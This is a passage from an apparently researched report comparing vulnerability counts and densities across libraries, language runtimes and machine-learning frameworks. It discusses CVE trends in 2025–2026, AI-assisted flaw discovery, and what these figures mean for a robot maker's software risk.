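| OpenSSL, 1.0.0 to 1.0.2 | 1.19 | Added between versions |
| NSS, Mozilla's encryption library | 0.45 | Added between versions |
| Ubuntu Linux, 2010 to 2015 | 0.40 | Added between versions |
| Wireshark, a network analysis tool | 0.29 | Added between versions |
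| Tomcat 6.0 | 0.07 | Whole program |
| Several releases of Windows and Red Hat Linux | 0.002 to 0.011 | Whole system |

The first four figures come from Blessing and colleagues, who used the same method for each and chose projects with careful CVE records. Those densities differ by only a factor of four. But the figure for Ubuntu is at least 36 times the figure for any of the Red Hat releases, although both are Linux systems with many programs in common. Some of that gap must come from what the researchers counted and when, so densities from different studies are a poor basis for comparing two products.

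Even so, the table helps to show when line counts are useful. Its densities differ by a factor of up to about 540. A thousandfold difference in size, like the one between Linux and a microkernel, is larger than that. But an engineer choosing between two designs would usually face a twofold or tenfold difference, which a difference in density could outweigh.

### Language and age

Programming language is one clear cause of differences in vulnerability density. By the Android team's estimates, given in the previous section, the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities is 5,000 times higher in C and C++ than in Rust. In memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++, a mistake can make a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this.

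Those estimates count only memory-safety vulnerabilities. Blessing and colleagues found that about 37% of the CVEs in eight encryption libraries written in C or C++ were memory-management errors. If Android's C and C++ code had the same mix, it would have about 1.7 vulnerabilities of other kinds per KLOC in addition to its one memory-safety vulnerability. If Rust prevented none of those others, switching languages would reduce the total from 2.7 per KLOC to 1.7, which is a worthwhile improvement but far less than 5,000-fold.

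A robot's software mixes languages. Its control script may be in Python, while OpenCV and most of PyTorch's core are in C++. A total line count gives a line of Python, which can't normally corrupt memory, the same weight as a line of C++, which can.

The effect of age is harder to measure because it works in two directions. People have had longer to search old code, so more of its flaws have CVE numbers. But once developers have fixed those flaws, fewer remain.

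Vulnerabilities can take years to discover. The median time between the release of a vulnerability and the release of its fix was 4.1 years in OpenSSL and 12.4 years in Mozilla's NSS. Blessing and colleagues therefore studied older OpenSSL releases. A library released last year might have fewer CVEs per KLOC than one released ten years ago simply because people haven't yet found its flaws.

Old, stable code seems to have fewer remaining flaws. Reports about OpenBSD's original code declined, as described in the previous section, and Shin and colleagues found lower vulnerability densities in files with little recent change. A machine-learning framework whose developers rewrite large parts of it every year could therefore have more undiscovered flaws per line than one would expect from its CVE record.

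### Complexity

Complicated code should be harder to get right, so researchers have also tested whether complexity predicts vulnerabilities. A common measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches has one path, and each "if" adds another.

The results are mixed. Alenezi and Zarour (2020) reviewed several studies in *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security*. A study of 52 Firefox releases found a correlation of slightly more than 0.5 between complexity measures and vulnerabilities. Another, by Morrison and colleagues at Microsoft, found no significant connection and recommended measures designed specifically for security.

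Walden and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.31 between complexity and alert density when they combined all 14 PHP applications. Within single projects, the correlation between average cyclomatic complexity and alert density ranged from −0.96 in MantisBT to 0.88 in Roundcube. Correlations this strong in opposite directions are probably weak evidence about cause. Both complexity and alert density can drift steadily over two years of development, and any two quantities that do so will appear strongly correlated.

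Longer code tends to have more branches, so a study that doesn't separate length from complexity may attribute an effect of size to complexity. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) separated the two in a much larger comparison. After controlling for size, it found that complexity measures added little information about defects and vulnerabilities. A robot maker who already knows a library's line count would probably learn little more about its security from a complexity score.

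### Code written by people and by AI

That study mainly compared human code with AI code. The researchers collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects and gave the written description of each one to AI coding assistants, which produced their own versions. Static analysers then checked both. Because each pair was meant to do the same job, the comparison is fairer than one between unrelated programs.

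The AI versions had roughly half as many lines as the human code and half the cyclomatic complexity. In Python and Java, they still had more security findings, and more severe ones, which implies more than twice as many findings per line. If flaws depended only on size, the AI code would have had about half as many findings as the human code. In C, the AI code had fewer high-severity memory-safety findings than the human code.

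The assistants in the main comparison were older models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set chosen because it often led to flawed code. The analysers reported security findings on about a third of those 600 tasks.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), by contrast, reports that CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per KLOC of AI code in real projects and 13.56 per KLOC of human code. AI and human code had similar densities of high-risk alerts overall. AI code had more alerts per line than human code in C, about the same number in C# and JavaScript, and fewer in the other languages.

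The two studies used different analysers and different sets of alerts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. They also examined AI code at different stages. Improta and colleagues tested code as the assistants produced it, while developers may already have corrected and tested the code in a real project. A robot maker who uses an AI assistant to replace a library with a shorter version would reduce the line count, but the number of flaws might depend more on how carefully someone checked the new code.

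## What do vulnerability lists show for third-party libraries?

Libraries that read data from outsiders tend to have long lists of vulnerabilities, whatever their size. A robot maker that uses a machine-learning framework also gets many of these libraries and their flaws. The lists can also grow much faster than the code, as happened in 2026, when the yearly number of CVEs rose almost fourfold for the encryption library OpenSSL and more than sevenfold for the video library FFmpeg.

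### Fifteen flaws in 2017

Xiao and colleagues tested TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch and listed 15 flaws with CVE numbers, all in packages that the frameworks use. OpenCV had 11. NumPy, the image libraries JasPer and OpenEXR, and a Python module that reads sound files had one each. The listed threat for 12 of the 15 was a crash or other denial of service.

| Framework | Lines in the framework | Dependencies counted | Listed flaws in its packages |
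|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 887,000 | 97 | 2 |
| Torch | 590,000 | 48 | 11 |
| Caffe | 127,000 | 137 | 13 |

The larger the framework, the fewer flaws it had, but three frameworks are too few to show a trend. How each one read images explains the order. Caffe passed picture files to OpenCV, while TensorFlow had its own image code. Torch could read only a few picture formats by default, so the tested version had OpenCV added, and all 11 of its flaws came from OpenCV.

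Xiao and colleagues found no flaws in the frameworks' own code, but this is weak evidence that the code was safe. They relied mainly on fuzzing, and many fuzzers work by keeping any input that makes the program run new code. Almost every picture takes the same path through a neural network's layers, so the fuzzer gets little guidance there, whereas an image decoder has many branches that depend on the file's contents. Other researchers later found many flaws in the frameworks themselves.

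Two of the flaws in OpenCV's BMP decoder show how a number in a file can lead to a memory error. The first is the overflow, described earlier, that gave the researchers a remote command line. Each colour in the file's palette, or list of colours, takes up four bytes, and OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes, enough for 256 colours. If the file gave a count of 1,000, the decoder would copy 4,000 bytes, and the last 2,976 would overwrite whatever came next in memory with data chosen by the attacker who made the file. Checking that the count was no more than 256 before copying would prevent this.

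The second flaw involved the picture's height. BMP files usually store the bottom row first, so the decoder multiplied the height by the length of a row to find where to start writing. A false height could make it write outside the picture's memory. Xiao and colleagues warned that an attacker might use this to overwrite the network's classification. On the warehouse robot, that could change a box's classification to empty floor.

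The published patch checks a picture's width and height before decoding starts. Each must be above zero and no more than a set maximum, and the patch also limits the total number of pixels. It calculates that total by multiplying width by height using 64-bit numbers, because 32-bit numbers wrap round to zero at about 4.29 billion. A picture of 70,000 by 70,000 pixels has 4.9 billion pixels, but a 32-bit multiplication gives only 605 million. A program that used that figure would set aside about an eighth of the memory it needed.

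### FFmpeg, OpenSSL and curl in 2026

The list for curl, a library that transfers files over a network, grew just as sharply. The counts for FFmpeg come from stack.watch, a website that sorts CVE records by product and also has pages for OpenSSL and curl.

| Library | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026, to about November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 26 | 187 | 7.2 times |
| OpenSSL | 18 | 68 | 3.8 times |
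| curl | 9 | 69 | 7.7 times |

A week after the FFmpeg count, the security tracker of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had 43 newer FFmpeg entries, which would bring the total to about 230.

Increases this large can't come mainly from new code, and many of the flaws had been there for years. The most likely cause is that people are using AI tools to search for flaws faster. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the overall growth in CVEs to this.

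The curl project's developers work out which releases each flaw affects, so their list helps separate older flaws from newer ones. By mid-November 2026, they had published 239 flaws, 91 of them since releasing version 8.4.0 in October 2023. Of those 91, 54 were already in version 8.4.0, and most of the other 37 presumably came in with later changes. So even in a 30-year-old project, new code seems to have introduced about a dozen known flaws a year.

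The list of known flaws in a release grows for as long as people keep searching. In mid-November, curl 8.23.0 had no known flaws, 8.22.0 had 21 and 8.19.0 had 54. The newest release looks perfect mainly because its developers have just fixed every flaw they know about. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *A curl mountain movie* (2026) that version 7.34.0 had the most known flaws of any release so far, with 101 of the 206 known in June.

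This also affects vulnerability density. Curl has about 185,000 lines of C, so its 239 flaws give a density of 1.3 per KLOC, close to the 1.19 that Blessing and colleagues found for OpenSSL. The 21 known flaws in version 8.22.0 give 0.11 per KLOC, and version 8.23.0 has a density of zero. A robot maker comparing curl with another library could therefore get very different results depending on which flaws it counts.

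### How serious the listed flaws are

Most of the recent flaws in curl and OpenSSL are minor. Of the 87 flaws that curl's developers numbered 149 to 235, they rated only one as high severity, according to curl's filtered list. That flaw, published on 14 October 2026, is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using memory it has already released. It can happen when curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. Only two curl flaws have ever been rated critical, both buffer overflows, published in 2000 and 2013.

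OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists eight flaws in the 3.5 series that the developers published in November 2026 and rated low. One affects only programs that pass an existing list of certificates to a particular function and keep using the list after the function fails. The developers expect that very few programs do this.

OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.3* describes a more serious case from January, a high-severity overflow in the code that reads CMS (a format for encrypted and signed messages). An attacker could trigger it by putting malicious encryption settings in a message.

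The website cve.yack.one listed 310 CVEs for OpenSSL in October. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used includes only one of them, Heartbleed. Attackers may have used some of the other 309 too, because CISA adds only flaws for which it has evidence of an attack. Still, the difference between the two lists shows why the number of new CVEs in a year, such as 68, doesn't measure the number of break-ins.

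### Why decoders and parsers recur

A parser works out the structure of its input, and a decoder turns compressed or encoded data back into a usable form. Both read data that may come from an untrusted source, and that data often includes its own sizes and counts. The programmer has to check each of these numbers before using it.

FFmpeg's vulnerability list for 2026 contains many mistakes like the one in OpenCV's palette code. For example, FFmpeg's GIF encoder allocated memory based on the row length of a video's first frame, then wrote past the end of that memory if a later frame had longer rows. In another case, the header of a JPEG XL picture could declare a huge number of entries, and FFmpeg would keep looping without checking whether the file was long enough to hold them.

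OpenSSL had a similar problem with certificates. To encrypt a message, it picks a random whole number smaller than a value called the group order, and picks again if the number is zero. A malicious certificate could set the group order to 1, which would leave zero as the only option and make OpenSSL loop forever. The fix makes it stop and report an error.

Media libraries also support many formats that hardly anyone uses. One of FFmpeg's 2026 flaws is in its decoder for a LucasArts video game animation format. Because FFmpeg comes with OpenCV, a warehouse robot may have this decoder installed even though it will never play such a file.

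The types of flaw also depend on the language and what the software does. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, collected 31,267 vulnerability reports on open-source packages in ten programming languages. In C and C++ packages, the most common types were use-after-free and heap overflow, with 135 reports each, followed by reading past the end of a buffer, with 126. In Python packages, the most common accidental flaw was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website, with 344 reports. Path traversal, in which a file name leads a program out of the folder it should stay in, was second with 187.

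Even in C, many flaws have nothing to do with memory. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg estimated that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities the curl team had confirmed so far in 2026. He was responding to people who had used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust. In one case, 185,000 lines of C became 340,000 lines of Rust. An engineer who judged exposure by line count would rate the Rust version as 84% more exposed, although it does the same job in a language that prevents some mistakes C allows.

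Decoders and parsers may also be over-represented on the lists because they are easy to test. A fuzzer can feed an image decoder millions of damaged files and record every crash. It is much harder to automate finding mistakes in the rules about who may control a robot.

### From SQLite to TensorFlow

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, looked for flaws that machine-learning projects had inherited. They searched the public discussions of 845 popular GitHub projects for words such as "vuln" and "cve", added nine projects from a database of Python vulnerabilities, and traced each CVE to the package responsible.

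TensorFlow had inherited 42 flaws from eight packages:

- 17 from curl
- 16 from SQLite, a small database engine that other programs include
- 4 from libjpeg-turbo, a JPEG decoder
- 1 each from five others, including ICU, a library for handling text in many languages

Two packages accounted for 79% of the inherited flaws. ICU has more code than curl but contributed only one flaw. On this evidence, a robot maker would learn more from knowing which libraries a framework includes than from counting their lines of code. But the count covers only flaws mentioned in the places the researchers searched, so a widely used project like TensorFlow could have a longer list because more people discuss it.

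One of the 16 SQLite flaws, CVE-2021-20227, shows how a flaw in a library can affect software built with it. The flaw was a use-after-free that someone able to run database queries could trigger. SQLite's developers fixed it, but TensorFlow is built with its own copy of SQLite, so users needed a new TensorFlow as well. When someone opened an issue asking TensorFlow's developers to upgrade, a reply pointed out that the development version already had SQLite 3.35.5, which is newer than the fixed release. Anyone using an older published version of TensorFlow would still have had the old copy.

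Updating the operating system wouldn't have helped either, because Linux usually has its own copy of SQLite, and replacing that copy leaves TensorFlow's unchanged. A robot maker would have to wait for a new version of TensorFlow, test the robot with it and send the update to every machine.

Tidjon and Khomh found similar chains elsewhere. Gym, a toolkit for training AI agents by trial and error, inherited CVE-2021-27921 from Pillow, Python's main image library. Pillow did not properly check the stated size of images stored in a file format used by some video games, so it could try to reserve a very large amount of memory.

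The most serious chain began with Log4j, a Java library that programs use to log events. An attacker who got a Java program to log a certain piece of text could make Log4j download and run the attacker's code. The flaw affected Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, and MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments. Developers who used either tool from Python might not have known that it included Java, so they might not have thought to check it for the flaw.

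### How long flaws stay unfixed

The longest period in which a flaw is dangerous is usually the time before anyone reports it. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), Stenberg wrote that it takes about six years for half of curl's flaws to be reported. Two of the flaws that OpenSSL's developers published in November 2026, including the endless loop, date back at least to version 1.0.2, released in 2015.

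Akhavani and colleagues measured the time between the first release with a flaw and the first later release without it. The average rose from 1,056 days (2.9 years) to 1,956 days (5.4 years) over the period they studied, 2017 to early 2025. They had wanted to measure the time from a flaw's disclosure to its fix, but many reports had no disclosure date and, in some that did, the fix had come first.

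They concluded that flaws were lasting longer even though more people were contributing to open-source projects. But the figure doesn't show that developers have become slower at fixing the flaws they know about. When someone finds and fixes a ten-year-old flaw, the average goes up, although the software has become safer. The packages have also aged, and a flaw can't have lasted five years in a package that is only two years old.

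Developers can move quickly when they think a flaw is serious. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl team brought forward its October 2026 release by a few weeks after receiving a report of one flaw. The release fixed that flaw and 21 less serious ones. The high-severity HTTP/2 flaw published the same day had been in curl since version 8.12.0, released in February 2025. If it was the one reported, it went unreported for over a year and a half and was then fixed within weeks.

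Fixes then take time to reach users. Debian's tracker showed more than 130 of the year's FFmpeg flaws still open in the stable release on 27 November 2026. Debian's developers had marked the fixes as "postponed", which means the flaws are less urgent and can wait for a later update. Judging by their descriptions, many of these flaws appear to be fixed already in FFmpeg 9.1. A robot maker who relies on Debian's packages would therefore have to wait for the fixes or build a newer FFmpeg. The older version does avoid a few of the flaws, which are in code added later.

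Some machines never get fixes for vulnerabilities in their libraries, because robots and cars can stay in use for ten years or more, while support for a library version often ends sooner. stack.watch gives 11 September 2023 as the end of support for OpenSSL 1.1.1 and 7 September 2026 for version 3.0. Support for version 3.5 runs until April 2030. Tidjon and Khomh recorded a similar problem with TensorFlow. When someone asked about a crash in version 1.15.5, a reply said that the developers no longer patched versions 1.15 and 2.0 because it was too expensive.

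### Malicious packages

Besides accidental flaws, vulnerability lists include packages written to attack whoever installs them. Akhavani and colleagues found 4,456 reports of such malicious packages, of which 3,893 concerned npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and 518 concerned PyPI, its Python equivalent. They calculated that malicious packages made up 49% of all vulnerability reports for npm and 14% for PyPI. Counting both kinds of report together can therefore mislead readers about how carefully JavaScript or Python developers write code.

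None of the reports on C and C++ packages were of this kind. Those languages have no central collection where a stranger can upload a package, but attackers can still put malicious code in their libraries, as the backdoor in the C library liblzma showed.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack on PyTorch users in late 2022. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds needed a package called torchtriton at the time, which the developers kept in their own collection, separate from PyPI. An attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. When users told Python's installer, pip, to search both PyTorch's collection and PyPI, it chose the package from PyPI.

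A program in the false package collected user names, network addresses, files from the user's home folder and environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. It then sent them to the attacker. The attack did not depend on a bug in PyTorch's millions of lines of code, so even a perfect static analyser checking that code would not have detected it.

The installer's rule for choosing between two packages also meant that PyTorch's users were in effect trusting anyone who could register an unused name on PyPI, including the attacker, whom they had not chosen to trust.

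The risk of receiving malicious code depends on how many people and organisations can put code on the machine, and hardly at all on how much code they write. Suppose each publisher has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing something malicious, either on purpose or because someone has stolen their account. If these events are independent, a robot maker that relies on 100 publishers has a 1% chance of receiving malicious code in a given year, and one that relies on 1,000 has a 9.5% chance.

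The study of 1,244 Java projects suggested that ten small libraries would have about as many accidental flaws as one large library of the same total length. But if the ten small libraries come from ten publishers, they bring about ten times the risk of malicious code.

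## What do vulnerability lists show for language runtimes?

A robot maker can often drop or replace a library, but a Python program can't run without a language runtime. Most of the listed flaws in CPython, the standard Python runtime, are in code that unpacks archives, reads data formats or handles web connections. Few are in the part that executes programs. A flaw there can affect almost everything written in the language, as website owners learned in October 2026 from two critical flaws in PHP.

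### What a runtime contains

CPython has these main parts:

- The interpreter translates a program into simple instructions called bytecode and carries them out.
- The memory manager sets aside memory for each list or piece of text and releases it when the program no longer needs it.
- The standard library provides modules for common jobs, such as opening zip files, downloading web pages and checking certificates.
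- Bundled libraries come from other projects. One is Expat, an XML parser written in C.

Runtimes for other languages have similar parts. Those for Java and JavaScript usually also include a compiler that turns frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs.

Careful programming can't make up for a flaw in the runtime. The warehouse robot's script may check that a list isn't empty before reading the first box from it, but CPython's C code does the actual reading. If the memory manager has already released the list's memory by mistake, the script's check won't stop CPython from reading it.

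### CPython's record

CPython had fewer than 20 CVEs in every year from 2007 to 2024 and just over 20 in 2025. A projection based on the first months of 2026 put that year's total at about 65, according to *Security* (hugovk, 2026), a post by Python release manager Hugo van Kemenade. Python's developers announced eight CVEs in one week of January 2026 (Coopersmith, 2026). Python's security-announce list (2025) had only two announcements in all of October 2025.

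Reports to Python's security team rose even faster. The team received 175 through GitHub in the first half of 2026, compared with 41 in all of 2025. Part of that increase came from asking people to use GitHub instead of email, but email discussions also rose, from about 15 a month to as many as 50. Many of the reports were ordinary bugs or not bugs at all.

CPython has few listed vulnerabilities for its size. *Python Software Foundation CPython Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects CVE records, lists 59 since 2021, none of which are in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Curl's developers published 91 in about three years. Curl is a seventh the size of CPython by the line counts in CISA's *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), so it had more than ten times as many published vulnerabilities per line.

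stack.watch's *Cpython Cpython* describes 26 flaws from 2026, up to mid-November. Sorted by the code they affect, they fall into these groups:

| Part of CPython | CVEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Archives and compression | 8 | tar, zip and bzip2 files |
| Web connections, cookies and certificates | 7 | The cookie and ssl modules |
| Data formats and text | 7 | HTML, XML and CSV |
| Files and folders | 2 | Temporary folders |
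| Start-up and importing modules | 2 | The search for Python's own files on Windows |

None of the 26 flaws are in the code that runs bytecode or in the memory manager. But the page is incomplete. It lists no CPython flaws for 2025 and only two of at least eight that Python's security-announce list (2026) reported in April. Five of the six missing flaws are also in the standard library, and the other is in a debugging feature.

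Replacing the interpreter wouldn't remove most of these flaws. PyPy, another Python interpreter, reuses much of CPython's standard library, so Debian's tracker lists it as affected by several CPython flaws in modules for zip files, cookies and email.

CVE counts may also understate the problems in the core. Galindo (2026), announcing Python 3.14.8 and updates to four older series, listed a security fix that has no CVE number, for a crash when Python formats a number with extremely high precision. Under Python's *Security policy*, people should check a bug against the project's threat models before reporting it as a vulnerability, so the CVE count depends partly on what those models cover.

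### Serious cases in 2025 and 2026

Python's developers rated one of the April flaws critical, though stack.watch gives it a score of 8.1, which is "high". It was a use-after-free in the modules that decompress gzip, bzip2 and LZMA data, all of which rely on C code. It affected only programs that ran out of memory during decompression and then used the same decompressor again. Programs that decompress data with a single function call were safe. In June the developers announced a similar flaw, in which reusing a bzip2 decompressor after an error could make Python write outside a buffer.

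Python's tar module had four of the 26 flaws, and the developers fixed another in October. Tar files can contain links to other files, so Python has filters to stop an archive from affecting anything outside the folder where the user unpacks it. A flaw published in September, with a score of 8.4, let a specially made archive bypass two of these filters and expose the contents of a file elsewhere on the machine. People often share datasets as tar archives, so a robot maker could encounter this flaw while preparing training data.

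Debian's list includes two Python flaws from late 2025 caused by relying on a size stated in the data without checking it, a mistake behind many decoder flaws too. One was in the code that reads property lists, a settings format common on Apple computers, and the other in the code that reads replies from web servers. Either could make Python use up a machine's memory.

A mistake in the ssl module was harder to notice. If a program asked Python to check that a certificate matched a website's name but didn't supply the name, Python skipped the check without raising an error. An attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could then pose as the intended one. Since the October fix, Python 3.13 and later versions raise an error. Versions 3.10 to 3.12 only give a warning, because an error might break existing programs.

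A runtime sometimes needs an update because of a failure elsewhere. In October 2026, someone compromised keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues certificates confirming the identity of websites. Python's package installer, pip, comes with a list of trusted certificate issuers, so Python's developers had to replace it. *Python 3.15.1, 3.14.9 and 3.13.17 are out* (van Kemenade, 2026) announced the new releases on 21 October. Five days later, van Kemenade announced Python 3.15.2 and updates to four older series, all of which blocked the compromised keys in the ssl module itself. The updates to the three oldest series also fixed two CVEs in Expat.

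A robot maker using Python 3.13 therefore had three releases to test and install in October. A maker using Python 3.10 didn't get the block, because that series had received its final release on 1 October.

### Memory-safe languages on unsafe code

Python, Java and JavaScript are memory-safe because the runtime manages memory for the programmer. But the runtimes themselves contain a lot of C and C++. CISA's counts from 2024, which include tests, were:

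| Project | Total KLOC | KLOC in memory-unsafe languages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDK (Java's runtime and development tools) | 8,172 | 2,101 | 26% |
| Node.js | 7,963 | 3,602 | 45% |
| PHP | 2,798 | 1,391 | 50% |
| Go | 2,213 | 133 | 6% |
| CPython | 1,566 | 629 | 40% |

Java has more than three times as many lines of memory-unsafe code as CPython, though they make up a smaller share of its code. Go's developers wrote most of its compiler, runtime and standard library in Go, so a runtime doesn't have to be written mostly in C.

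Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser using V8, the C++ engine that also runs JavaScript in Chrome. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8. An attacker could combine the flaws to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Google has fixed the problem.

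The risk from a V8 flaw depends on who supplies the JavaScript. Any website can send code to a browser, while a Node.js program usually runs only code that its owner has installed. An AI agent that uses Chrome to visit unfamiliar websites faces the same risk as the browser, even if the agent itself is written in Python.

CISA, the FBI and the Australian and Canadian cybersecurity agencies examined how common this mixture is. They counted the lines of code in each language in 172 projects from a list of critical open-source software. They found that 52% of the projects contained code in memory-unsafe languages and that 55% of all the lines were in those languages.

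A project counted toward the 52% if it had any memory-unsafe code. A Python tool called packaging counted because of six lines of C in a test, and the median project had only 25 lines of memory-unsafe code. The 55% depends heavily on Linux, because four of the six largest projects are versions of the Linux kernel that share most of their code. If Linux counts only once, the share falls to about 43%.

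The agencies also looked at the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages. Ansible manages groups of computers, Distribution stores and delivers packaged software, and Home Assistant controls household devices.

| Project | Language | Own KLOC | Memory-unsafe | Dependencies | KLOC with dependencies | Memory-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible | Python | 171 | 0 | 8 | 693 | 19 (2.7%) |
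| Distribution | Go | 600 | 10 (1.7%) | 283 | 18,001 | 227 (1.3%) |
| Home Assistant | Python | 1,792 | 0 | 44 | 2,379 | 44 (1.9%) |

All three relied on memory-unsafe code, much of it for graphics, encryption or compression. The percentages are small partly because the agencies left out a lot of code. One of Ansible's dependencies uses OpenSSL, which they didn't count. They can't have counted CPython either, since it has more than twice as many lines as their total for Ansible.

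Adding all of OpenSSL and CPython, by the agencies' line counts, would raise Ansible's total from 693,000 lines of code to about 3.25 million and its memory-unsafe share from 2.7% to 38%. These figures somewhat overstate how much code runs, because the counts include tests. A robot maker whose script is entirely in Python could still have far more memory-unsafe code installed than you would expect from a list of its Python packages.

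### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is used mainly for websites, and nearly 70% of websites run it, according to Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released versions that fixed two critical vulnerabilities. Under the right conditions, either could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses.

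WordPress, a program for running websites, is written in PHP and JavaScript. By CISA's count, it has just over a million lines of code, none in a memory-unsafe language. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) still urged site owners to act because of a flaw in PHP that WordPress' developers hadn't caused. On one common type of server, an attack could begin before any of a website's own code ran, so no check in WordPress could have prevented it. Wikipedia's operators took some services offline until they could install the fix.

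PHP's developers saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. They suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it but couldn't find a way. They struggled to agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash PHP or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Work stopped and restarted for months, and the PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

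The security company Calif began another audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a practical attack with the same root cause. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif found the flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wiz also used AI models, and that Calif thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

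The fix came 71 days after Calif's report. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, OpenAI said the fix took this long because it required major changes to the PHP engine. Changing how a runtime handles errors is riskier than adding a size check to an image decoder, because any program or extension may rely on the old behaviour. PHP published further security releases on 19 November (*News Archive*, 2026), so site owners who had installed the October fix soon had another update to install.

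PHP is rarely the control language of an autonomous system, but most machine-learning and agent code runs on CPython, where a comparable flaw could affect robots, model training and AI agents at once. CPython has few listed flaws in its interpreter and memory manager, but this is only limited reassurance, because the PHP flaws had existed for decades in code that runs on almost every request. One of them had no CVE number even after developers had seen the first signs of it.

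## What do vulnerability lists show for machine-learning frameworks?

A machine-learning framework is often the largest program that a robot maker installs on top of the operating system. In a comparison of five machine-learning projects, the larger ones tended to have more flaws, but the number of flaws per thousand lines of code varied almost tenfold. Many of the worst flaws that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 were in small stretches of code that load model files or accept messages over a network, and had little to do with size.

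### Why frameworks are large

Developers build neural networks out of operators, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two matrices or averaging a block of pixels. The operators pass data to one another as tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A colour picture is a tensor whose three dimensions are height, width and colour.

A large framework has thousands of operators. Most need separate code for ordinary processors and for graphics chips (GPUs), and many need more code for training. The framework also includes a compiler that combines operators to make a model run faster, code to read and write model files, and network services that let several machines share the work. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted about 2.95 million lines of C, C++ and Python in TensorFlow as of January 2023,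 more than three times the total Xiao and colleagues reported in 2017.

Each operator has to work out how much memory its result will need. One of the most common operators is convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers over a picture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, give the rule for the height of its output:

- output height = (H + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

H is the height of the picture, P is the number of blank rows added at each of the top and bottom, K is the height of the grid, D is the spacing between the grid's rows, and S is how many rows the grid moves at each step. A picture with 128 rows, one blank row at each end, and a grid of five adjacent rows that moves one row at a time gives an output of 126 rows. If the code sets aside memory for 126 rows but writes 128, the last two overwrite other memory.

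Programmers write most GPU code by hand and calculate memory addresses themselves to make the code faster, so it's easy to make mistakes like this one. The consequences can be severe because GPUs don't stop a program from overwriting its own instructions.

### Flaws in five projects

Researchers have looked for security bugs in machine-learning code since at least 2017, when *Summoning Demons* used a form of fuzzing to find some that attackers could exploit. Lai and colleagues did a much larger study of TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Caffe and Keras, a Python library that makes TensorFlow easier to use. They searched the projects' histories for words such as "overflow", "crash" and "malicious" and found 9,917 code changes, to which they added 443 CVE records. Two of the researchers reviewed all 10,360 items by hand and identified 3,049 vulnerabilities.

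| Project | KLOC | Vulnerabilities identified | Per KLOC | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,951 | 2,154 | 0.73 | 407 |
| PyTorch | 1,988 | 217 | 0.11 | 1 |
| OpenCV | 1,408 | 563 | 0.40 | 35 |
| Keras | 194 | 45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Caffe | 67 | 70 | 1.05 | 0 |

Across the five projects, the rank correlation between size and the number of vulnerabilities identified is 0.8. If size and vulnerability count were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that bigger frameworks have more flaws. The densities are a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities in any one project. PyTorch, for example, has 30 times as many lines as Caffe but only three times as many vulnerabilities.

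The CVE column is even less useful for comparing projects, because only TensorFlow's developers published security advisories as part of the project. Caffe's density is also uncertain, because Xiao and colleagues counted 127,000 lines in it, nearly twice as many as Lai and colleagues did. The larger count would reduce the density to 0.55.

The study also uses "vulnerability" broadly. Its examples include a possible division by zero in a Keras layer and PyTorch running out of memory on a computer with mismatched GPUs. Both are real bugs, but it isn't clear how an attacker would use them, so the 3,049 vulnerabilities are best read as bugs that might matter for security.

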